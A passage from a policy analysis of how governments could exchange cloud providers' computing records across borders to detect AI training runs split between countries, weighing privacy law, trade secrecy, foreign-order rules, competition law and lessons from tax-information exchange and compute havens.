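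| More data than necessary | A closed list of fields, with owners' details sent only when company records do not settle the case |
| People not informed | A duty on providers to tell owners and managers, when the customer signs, that the data may go abroad |
| No assessment of the effects on privacy | An assessment before the first exchange |
| No equivalent data in return | The same reporting floor and the same fields for every country |
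| Exceptions used for continuous transfers | A binding agreement that gives people a way to complain and to correct errors |

The duty to send equivalent data would be awkward for the United States. Its 2024 proposal exempted American-owned customers, and if it kept that exemption, France would send records of French customers but receive no records of comparable American ones.

### How specific a request must be

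If countries exchange computing records on request instead, the requesting authority will have to explain its request. In cases about tax requests between EU countries, the CJEU has ruled on how much the authority must explain. These rulings do not bind the United States or China, but a French court would probably consult them.

In *Berlioz* (C-682/15), French tax officials wanted to know whether a French company could pay dividends to its Luxembourg parent, Berlioz, without withholding tax. Luxembourg ordered Berlioz to supply information. Berlioz answered most of the questions but refused to give the names and addresses of its shareholders and the size of their holdings, which it considered irrelevant. Luxembourg fined it €250,000.

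The Court ruled in 2017 that Berlioz could challenge the order as well as the fine. Luxembourg had to check that the information was not "manifestly devoid" of any foreseeable relevance to the French investigation, and its courts had to be able to review that check. Berlioz was entitled to know who was under investigation and for what tax purpose, but not to read the whole request.

*État luxembourgeois* (C-245/19) arose from the Spanish tax authority's requests for information about an artist's contracts and bank accounts. In 2020 the Court held that a company or bank that receives an order must be able to challenge it without first disobeying it and risking a penalty. The taxpayer need not be able to challenge the order directly at that stage if other remedies exist later. The Spanish authority did not have to identify each document, because it had named the taxpayer, the period and the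 kinds of contract and payment involved.

Under these rulings, the French provider in the example run could go to court before France collected its records for Washington, but the developer might have to wait until afterwards. Washington's request would be specific enough if it named the developer, gave the dates of the American part of the run and asked for records of jobs that used more than a stated number of chips.

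A request about unnamed customers is harder to justify. In a later Luxembourg case (C-437/19), the Court in 2021 accepted a request about a company's unnamed shareholders and beneficial owners, on condition that the group was limited and its members were reasonably suspected of breaking the law. The OECD sets much the same conditions for group requests. The size of a customer's job would not be enough by itself. A request might succeed if the American authority could show that a model file of several terabytes had left the American site for France the day before a job of the same size as the American one began there.

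Court challenges can outlast a training run. The judgment in *Berlioz* came more than two years after Luxembourg's order. Routine reporting under a general law would avoid a separate dispute over each order, although companies could still challenge the law itself. Routine reports are also more likely to arrive in time, but single requests are easier to reconcile with the GDPR.

### Trade secrets and foreign orders

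Trade secrecy does not stop a government from requiring reports. The 2016 directive leaves in place laws that make companies disclose secrets to authorities in the public interest. Officials who receive those secrets must then protect them. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal companies' secrets unless the law authorises it. An American agency would therefore need clear legal authority to send France information about the American third of the run.

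The AI Act allows such exchanges, within limits. Under Article 78, authorities must protect trade secrets and security interests, may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission and EU governments may exchange confidential information with a foreign regulator when necessary, provided they have a confidentiality arrangement with that country that guarantees adequate protection. A 2026 amendment left the Act's governance framework intact, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce.

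But Article 78 covers only information that authorities obtain under the AI Act, and most of that comes from developers. With a suitable arrangement, the Commission could tell an American regulator that the developer had declared 8 × 10^25 FLOP. It could not use the article to send data centres' job records, because the Act does not require data centres to hand them over.

Another EU law, the Data Act, has applied since September 2025 and covers cloud companies that receive demands from abroad. Article 32 requires providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if this would conflict with EU or national law. The article was probably meant to protect customers' stored files, but its wording seems broad enough to include records of the chips and hours a customer used.

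Like Article 48 of the GDPR, Article 32 recognises a foreign order that rests on an international agreement. Without an agreement, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to give reasons, be proportionate and be specific, for example by linking it to certain suspects or offences. A court there must also be able to hear the provider's objections and take account of interests that EU law protects. Even then, the provider may hand over only the minimum. An American order to report every large job in France each month would fail, because it would not concern any particular suspect or offence.

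The Digital Omnibus would change other parts of the Data Act. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft from June, would let companies withhold trade secrets from the data they must share with users of their products and other firms, if the secrets might leak to countries with weaker protection. It would also narrow public bodies' power under the Act to demand business data, from cases of "exceptional need" to "public emergencies". France could hardly use such a power to collect routine computing records, so it would need a law written for the purpose.

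The governments' October position still included protection of trade secrets (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Czechia thought the June draft made refusals too easy, and it also wanted Commission guidelines on requests from foreign governments (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)*, 2026). None of these amendments is law yet.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 works in the opposite direction. It requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it, when they receive a valid order. An agency with subpoena powers can obtain a customer's name, address, times and types of service, network address and source of payment. These are many of the fields that would link the parts of a split run. Investigators generally need a court order for more detailed usage records, and to get one they must present specific facts showing that the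 records matter to a criminal investigation.

If an American company owned the French data centre, an American investigator could therefore demand the customer's details without asking France. The company might then have to break either American or European law. The investigator would also need a lawful reason to ask. Breaking export controls can be a crime, but failing to report a large training run under California's or New York's law leads to civil penalties.

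The CLOUD Act also allows agreements that let a foreign government send orders directly to American providers. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The orders must concern serious crime and identify a specific person, account or similar target, so neither country could use them to collect records of every large computing job.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without the government's approval. Serious violations can lead to a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and the loss of a company's business licence. The law does not define a law-enforcement body, and an AI regulator or export-control office could well count as one. The Chinese provider would therefore risk penalties if it replied to France without approval.

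But the same article lets Chinese authorities handle foreign requests under treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. The provider could lawfully report to the Chinese government, which would then decide whether to send France the record of the last 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Article 36 applies to data stored in China, so it would not by itself stop a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia from reporting to Malaysian officials.

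### Why providers should not simply tell each other

Providers could avoid some of these difficulties by comparing customer lists, but competition law restricts such exchanges. If three cloud companies share the names and computing volumes of their largest customers, each learns which customers its rivals serve and which customers may soon need more chips. The companies could use this information to divide up the market or keep prices high.

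Egan and Heim suggest antitrust guidance or statutory protection for compute providers that share information, following a precedent in cybersecurity. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that a well-designed scheme for sharing information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and in 2015 Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law.

The precedent is not close, because a report on a cyber threat describes an attack, whereas a report on a split run has to identify a paying customer and how much it buys. The agencies have also become stricter. In 2023 they withdrew guidance for health care that had treated some exchanges as safe if a third party collected the data, the data was more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed to each published figure. Computing records could not have met those conditions anyway, because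 detecting a split run requires recent records that name the customer.

Reporting through an authority largely solves the problem, because the law requires each provider to send its records to its own government and no provider sees another's. Heim and colleagues expect oversight of providers to have little effect on competition, since it would affect only customers whose jobs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A reporting threshold of 10^24 FLOP would affect many more customers.

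Officials could still leak the information by accident. If the French authority asked its provider whether it knew that the customer also rented 11,600 H100s in the United States, the question would reveal a rival's sale. The authority should ask the developer instead.

### Objections to bulk reporting

Heim and colleagues compare compute providers with phone and internet companies, which some governments require to keep records of their customers' activities. Civil-liberties groups would see that comparison as a warning. In *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, Berthélémy and Lund (2026) report that Belgium has had two such laws struck down after CJEU judgments. They argue that its third, from 2022, is targeted only in name, because its geographical criteria cover almost the whole country.

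A reporting floor can come to cover more organisations in the same way, without any change in the law. If the price of computation halved every two years, the cost of a training run at a floor of 10^24 FLOP would fall from about $1.4 million to about $350,000 in four years, and many universities and small firms would have to report. Parliament or the regulator would need to review the floor regularly and raise it when it no longer served its purpose.

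In September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the CJEU on the Belgian law in an opinion that the Court is free to reject. He thought countries could require general retention of traffic and location data under strict conditions. According to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), companies would have to keep different categories of data in genuinely watertight separation, so that nobody could combine them and draw precise conclusions about users' private lives. He found that the Belgian law failed this test and gave companies too much discretion, letting some decide what to keep and for how long. Berthélémy and Lund object that his reasoning clears the way for mass retention across the EU.

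His opinion concerns communications, not rented chips, but its reasoning would be a problem for a computing register that exists to combine records. Governments would have to argue that a list of companies and their chips reveals little about anyone's private life. That argument is convincing for chip counts but weaker for the login addresses of individual engineers, which could show where and when they work. Providers should keep those addresses themselves until an authority has a specific case.

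Some objections are about who receives the data and how they might use it, more than how much is collected. A founder who has fled China might not want Beijing to learn where the company rents its chips and who pays for them. Other governments might use the records to help domestic competitors. A purpose limit forbids both, but a sender such as France could not easily tell whether a foreign authority had broken it, and could not take the records back. Its main remedy would be to stop sending data, as Global Forum members do when a partner's safeguards fail. It might be better never to send data to some countries, even if this leaves part of a run undetected.

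Minimisation, which means collecting and sending no more than the task requires, limits the damage when safeguards fail. The routine record could consist of a company number, the ultimate parent's number, the type and number of chips, the dates and a run identifier. Coded matching can reduce disclosure further, but owners' details may still fall under the GDPR because officials intend to identify the person after a match. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments' October position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds standards for coded data.

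Deletion is harder to arrange because authorities can add up the parts of a run only while they still have the records. If they deleted everything after six months, a developer could train for six months in France, then six in the United States, then six in China, and the French record would be gone before the Chinese part began. If Seferis and Fist are right that a plausible run lasts at most 18 months, keeping records for two years would leave some margin. After that, authorities could delete owners' details and keep only the run's identifier and total FLOP, in case someone later continued training the model.

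## Countries with little reason to cooperate

A government may have no reason to send computing records abroad, even when the law allows it. Suppose country C is a small state that hosts a third of the example run. The developer pays C's provider about $56 million. Most of that money leaves the country, because hardware makes up roughly 90 per cent of the cost of computing, as Lokshin estimates in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026), a World Bank working paper. Perhaps $6 million stays in C to pay for electricity, buildings and staff.

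Any harm from the model would spread much further. If the unreported run had an expected cost to the world of $300 million, and C bore 1 per cent of it, C would gain $6 million and expect to lose $3 million, so it would do better to host the run and keep quiet. A country with a sixth of the world's people, such as India or China, would expect to lose $50 million and would rather stop the run. The $300 million is invented, since nobody can reliably estimate such a cost, but small hosts have this incentive whenever they keep the income and share the risk with the rest of the world.

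Each country that joins an exchange makes the remaining outsiders more attractive to customers who want secrecy. If those customers spend $300 million a year in ten countries that keep no records, each country gets $30 million on average. If nine of them join, the last could get all $300 million, so it has more to lose by joining than any of the others had.

### Where the bank deposits went

Something similar happened with tax havens. In April 2009 the G20 countries threatened havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties for exchanging bank information on request. All of them agreed within five days, and they signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year. Nearly a third of their 2009 treaties were with other havens, which helped them reach 12 without conceding much.

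Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, used confidential Bank for International Settlements data on deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the depositor's country, from late 2003 to mid-2011. They followed pairs of countries, such as France and Switzerland, and compared those that signed a treaty with those that did not. On average, a treaty reduced deposits by about 11 per cent. If tax evaders owned half of the money, as the paper assumes, they withdrew about 22 per cent of theirs.

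Depositors moved little of the money in tax havens back home, and total deposits there stayed at around $2,700 billion from 2007 to 2011. When a country signed a treaty with one haven, its residents' deposits rose by about 1.2 per cent in each haven that had no treaty with it, but did not rise in havens that had one. Deposits grew by 60 per cent in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard, and fell by 15 per cent in Guernsey, which signed 19.

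After France and Switzerland agreed to exchange bank information, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people suggested moving $160 million from undeclared Swiss accounts to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay. None of the three had agreed to exchange information with France. The suggestion became public through secret recordings.

The evidence that treaties caused these movements is fairly strong, since deposits that banks hold with each other, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not respond to the treaties. When Johannesen and Zucman allowed for separate yearly changes in every depositor's country and every haven, they still found that treaties reduced deposits, but they could no longer detect the shift to other havens. They favour a "big bang" agreement that all havens join at once, because signing treaties one at a time lets evaders move their money to havens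 not yet covered.

The Common Reporting Standard came close to such an agreement, but the United States stayed out. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2018), in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard*, compared foreign deposits in the United States with those in other non-haven countries from late 2014 to autumn 2017. After the standard took effect, deposits in the United States rose 10.9 per cent relative to the others. The version published in 2020 put the increase at about $55 billion and the fall in foreign deposits in tax havens at about $45 billion.

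These totals do not show that the same people moved the same money. The standard's effect is also hard to separate from other changes in the United States at the time, such as the rise in interest rates. But the increase was immediate and lasted until the end of the period, which fits with some depositors looking for secrecy.

### How attractive a compute haven would be

A developer can move a training run only to a country with thousands of suitable chips, while a depositor can move money almost anywhere. The developer also has less to gain from moving. Lokshin models trade in computing among 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent, because chips cost much the same everywhere. Moving C's third of the run from the most expensive country to the cheapest would save the developer about $11 million at most.

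Other costs can easily cancel that saving. A local operator in a developing country may pay 10 percentage points more for capital than a large Western cloud company. According to Lokshin, this adds about $0.29 to the cost of a chip-hour, or $8 million for C's third. Buyers may also distrust a foreign government or its courts, and Lokshin counts this distrust as an extra cost. When it is included for buyers in rich countries, the low-cost developing countries lose nearly all their export potential.

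Investment so far fits this result. Kyrgyzstan is potentially the cheapest producer in the model but has only 5 megawatts of capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing countries, although their costs are only average. *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026), another World Bank study, likewise concludes that institutions, policy and risk help determine which countries specialise in cloud services.

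A country therefore cannot become a compute haven just by offering cheap power and not asking customers what they run. But Lokshin's model does not include customers who want to hide from their own government, and who might pay extra because C has poor relations with it. If a law forbade the example run, a few million dollars would matter little to a developer determined to do it anyway. However, the developer would have to trust C with the model itself, which could be worth far more than the rent.

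C would probably lose few of its ordinary customers by joining an exchange. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) compare the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries and find that construction speed matters most. A one-year delay costs an American site about $540 million over its life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. The United Arab Emirates is fastest, at about 22 months from approval to first operation, and Germany is slowest, at 42. A duty to report large jobs would not slow construction.

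### A tax on banks that do not report

The United States made foreign banks share information by threatening their income. If a foreign bank refuses to report its American customers under FATCA, anyone who pays it interest or dividends from American investments must withhold 30 per cent as tax. A bank that receives $100 million a year in such payments would lose $30 million. The bank cannot avoid the tax just by closing its American customers' accounts, because the tax also applies to payments it receives for itself and for other customers.

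Secrecy laws in many countries stopped banks from reporting directly to a foreign tax authority, so governments made agreements with the United States. Under the most common type, used by Belgium, banks report to their own government, which passes the data to the United States. Parrinello counts 113 countries with FATCA agreements.

FATCA changed how American investors behaved. In their review of earlier studies, Casi and colleagues report that investment from tax havens in American shares fell, which suggests that some Americans had been using havens to hide their investments in the United States. Investment in property and art, which the law does not cover, increased, and more people gave up their US citizenship.

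The United States' partners under FATCA, its law on foreign accounts, complain that they send more than they receive. Even the agreements that promise data in return commit the United States only to reporting certain income, such as interest and dividends, and not account balances or the people who own or control companies. Casi and colleagues describe FATCA as mainly about receiving information and the Common Reporting Standard as mainly about providing it. *Rethinking the United States's Approach to Fighting Tax Evasion*, a Michigan Journal of International Law article, recommends that the United States join the standard and that a FATCA-style penalty put pressure on countries that stay out.

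Countries in a computing exchange could similarly tax payments to providers that do not report. A 30 per cent tax on C's contract would come to about $17 million, more than the developer could save by choosing the cheapest country. But the developer could pay through a company outside the exchange or accept the extra cost. Chip licences, which the US remote-access rule already uses, are a closer equivalent to FATCA because most large data centres depend on American-designed chips, much as international banks depend on American investments.

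### Lists and trade bans

The Financial Action Task Force uses publicity to press countries to cooperate. Its grey list names countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses in their rules against money laundering, and its blacklist names those that do not cooperate. Banks and investors may reduce their business with a grey-listed country to avoid extra checks, or because they take the listing as a sign of risk, even though the listing does not forbid any transaction.

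*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) covers 89 countries, most of them emerging or developing economies, from 2000 to 2017. It uses lasso, a machine-learning method, to choose which other influences on capital flows to control for. Grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP on average, and direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans all fell. Inflows started to recover soon after the initial drop.

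Other researchers find weaker effects. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimate that inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, at most about a third of the earlier figure. Their estimate is smaller partly because they try to exclude changes banks make during the evaluation, before the Task Force publishes its decision. When a country leaves the list, only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows return. Several older studies found no consistent effect. One that used data from the SWIFT payment network found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments, with no consistent change in the number they sent.

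Even the lower estimates would worry a finance minister. But they measure how listing affects inflows, and Lagarda and Verastegui stress that they do not show whether it reduces money laundering. A government might pass a reporting law to get off a list of countries that keep no computing records, and then never check what its providers report. Listing also affected inflows mainly in emerging and developing economies and in countries open to trade and foreign capital. A computing list would therefore put more pressure on a small host country than on the United States or China.

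Such a list would work mainly through lenders. On Lokshin's figures, if lenders charged C's provider one percentage point more in interest, a chip-hour would cost about 3 cents more, which would add less than $1 million to the cost of C's third of the run. That would not deter a developer who wanted secrecy. But lenders would charge the higher rate on every data centre in C, so C's providers would have a reason to press their government to join the exchange.

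*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stronger penalty. An International AI Organization would certify countries that meet international standards for overseeing AI, rather than certifying companies or AI projects. Governments could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries.

If certification required a country to keep and exchange computing records, a developer who trained a third of a model in C could lose access to every market with such a ban. The developer, as well as C, would then have a reason to avoid unreported sites. But customs officers cannot tell by inspection whether an engineer used a banned model to design a car part, or where a developer trained a model. They would need a record of the training, which C refuses to supply. The ban would also have little effect on a company that used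 the model only internally, or on a government that trained one for its own use.

### Small hosts that want investment

A small host country is the easiest to persuade because it wants chips. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a six-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $350 million. If countries in the exchange got their chip licences six months sooner than others, C would risk losing far more by staying out than the $56 million its provider earns from the hidden job.

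Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose coalition of democracies, led by the United States, whose members would have preferential access to advanced chips and share standards, for example on data-centre security. They also propose common rules on transparency and incident reporting, but no exchange of cloud customers' records. Governments could make such an exchange a condition of preferential access. Its rules would have to be light, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that foreign regulation with sweeping compliance burdens could disrupt the coalition.

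Reciprocal data would matter less to C. A country with no large AI developer has little use for records of foreign training runs, though, like Malaysia, it might want to know who imports chips. It would have a greater need for technical help, including software to receive providers' reports and staff who can check them. In the tax system, countries must send data to receive it, and Parrinello recommends relaxing this rule for administrations with little capacity. For computing, C could instead send records first and receive other countries' data once it had shown that it could protect that data.

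C might also gain customers by joining. Lokshin concludes that poor countries' exports of computing depend more on credible institutions than on cheap electricity. A government that checks its data centres and shares the results might seem more trustworthy to buyers in rich countries. The model does not test this, and some buyers might dislike C sharing their records.

The Gulf states are in a stronger position because they have capital, can build quickly and have several potential partners. France and the United Arab Emirates, for example, are pursuing a joint data-centre venture worth more than $30 billion. But the Gulf states too depend on American chips, so the United States could make reporting a condition of supply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to work with the Gulf states without relying on them too heavily, partly because of their ties to China.

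### A rival with its own chips

Such pressure would have less effect on China, which hosted about 14 per cent of the world's advanced AI computing in 2025 and has a large home market for models that other countries refuse to let in. Its weakness is chip production. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that its output of AI chips was between 1 and 4 per cent of America's in 2025 and would be 1 to 2 per cent in 2026.

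But even a small share is enough for a single training run. If American production in one year equalled 5 million H100s, 1 per cent would be 50,000, more than the 34,800 in the example run. Restricting chip supply therefore limits how many large runs China can do, but does not make China report them.

Chinese chips could also weaken the pressure on small hosts, which could buy them without an American licence. This probably won't happen soon. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say China has more than enough power and land to use every chip it can plausibly make, so it may have few to export.

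A coalition of democracies would make it harder to include China in information sharing, because one of the coalition's aims is to stay ahead of China. The Chinese government would be unlikely to send details of Chinese developers' computing jobs to a group of rivals, and the United States has the same reason not to send American developers' records to China.

Both countries might accept a narrower exchange in which each gives the other exactly the same types of information. They could report the number, size and dates of runs above a threshold without naming the companies. If an unnamed developer split a run between the two countries, a shared run identifier could link the parts. Chinese law would allow this exchange if the government approved it.

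Some in China are interested in closer cooperation. In a study, the World Internet Conference identifies the exchange of information on cross-border risks as one of the clearest gaps in AI governance. It recommends coordinated verification so that countries can check and compare safety commitments. Contributors to the study include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Huawei, all of which sell cloud computing. However, the study does not represent any government's position, and it defines frontier AI by what a model can do, without a threshold for training computation. China might therefore be more willing to share test results and incident reports than FLOP totals.

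### A leading state that collects but does not share

The United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing in 2025. An exchange that included every other country would cover only about a quarter of that computing, while one that included every country except China would cover about 86 per cent. If the United States refused to join, it would therefore leave a much larger gap than any small haven could.

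The United States has reasons not to join an information-sharing arrangement. It can learn about some foreign data centres through chip licences without offering anything in return. Most of the largest developers are American, so other governments would learn a good deal about its leading companies from its records. It would also have to start collecting those records.

FATCA shows why partners may accept a one-sided arrangement. Each bank faced the 30 per cent tax whether or not the United States sent information in return, and no single government could do much to change that. A government that needs American chips is in a similar position. Partners would have more influence if they negotiated together and agreed to send their records only to countries that send equivalent ones.

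Other countries would have records to offer the United States, which learns little from chip licences about the jobs American developers run abroad. If it began requiring developers to declare large runs, it would need those records to check the declarations. American officials might at first agree only to answer limited questions, such as whether a run with a certain identifier has a part in the United States. France, for example, could then learn that its own records of a run were incomplete, but it would not receive an American company's full computing history.

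### What A and B can see if C stays out

A and B would still learn something about C's part of the run from their own records, because training in C involves moving a model file or updates across the border.

| C's part of the run | What A and B can see | What they still do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Comes last | A file of several terabytes leaves B for C | Whether training continues in C |
| Comes between A's and B's | A file leaves A for C, and a similar one reaches B later | How many chips C used in between |
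| Comes first | A large file arrives in A from C | How much computation went into it |
| Runs at the same time | Regular traffic with a site in C | How many chips C is using |
| Is the whole run | Nothing | That the run exists |

Suppose the parts run one after another, each takes 100 days, and C's comes in the middle. A and B together account for 8 × 10^25 FLOP, so C must add at least 2 × 10^25 for the run to reach the threshold. That takes about 5,800 H100s for 100 days. If reliable sales records show that C has fewer chips than this, A and B can conclude that the run probably stayed below the threshold. If C has more, they can ask the developer a specific question. They would miss the transfer, though, if the developer carried the file to C on disks.

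A and B could put the burden of proof on the developer. Their laws could presume that a large training job is part of a regulated run if the developer sends the model to a country outside the exchange or receives it from one. To rebut this, the developer would have to produce its contract, invoices and job records from C. An honest developer could often do so without help from C's government. A developer could forge these records, but they would have to match its payments and the times files crossed the border.

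This might lead a determined evader to avoid A and B. C's 11,600 chips could complete the example run in 300 days, well within the 18 months that Seferis and Fist consider plausible. If two countries with that many chips each stayed out of the exchange, the developer could train in both at once and finish in 150 days. With three, it would again need only 100. Each country that joins can therefore slow a hidden run, even if some countries never join.

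However, the run would take more than 18 months only if the exchange left the developer with fewer than about 6,300 H100s in all the outside countries combined. According to Lokshin, Armenia alone is installing 50,000 AI chips. If they are as fast as H100s, they could complete the example run in about 70 days.
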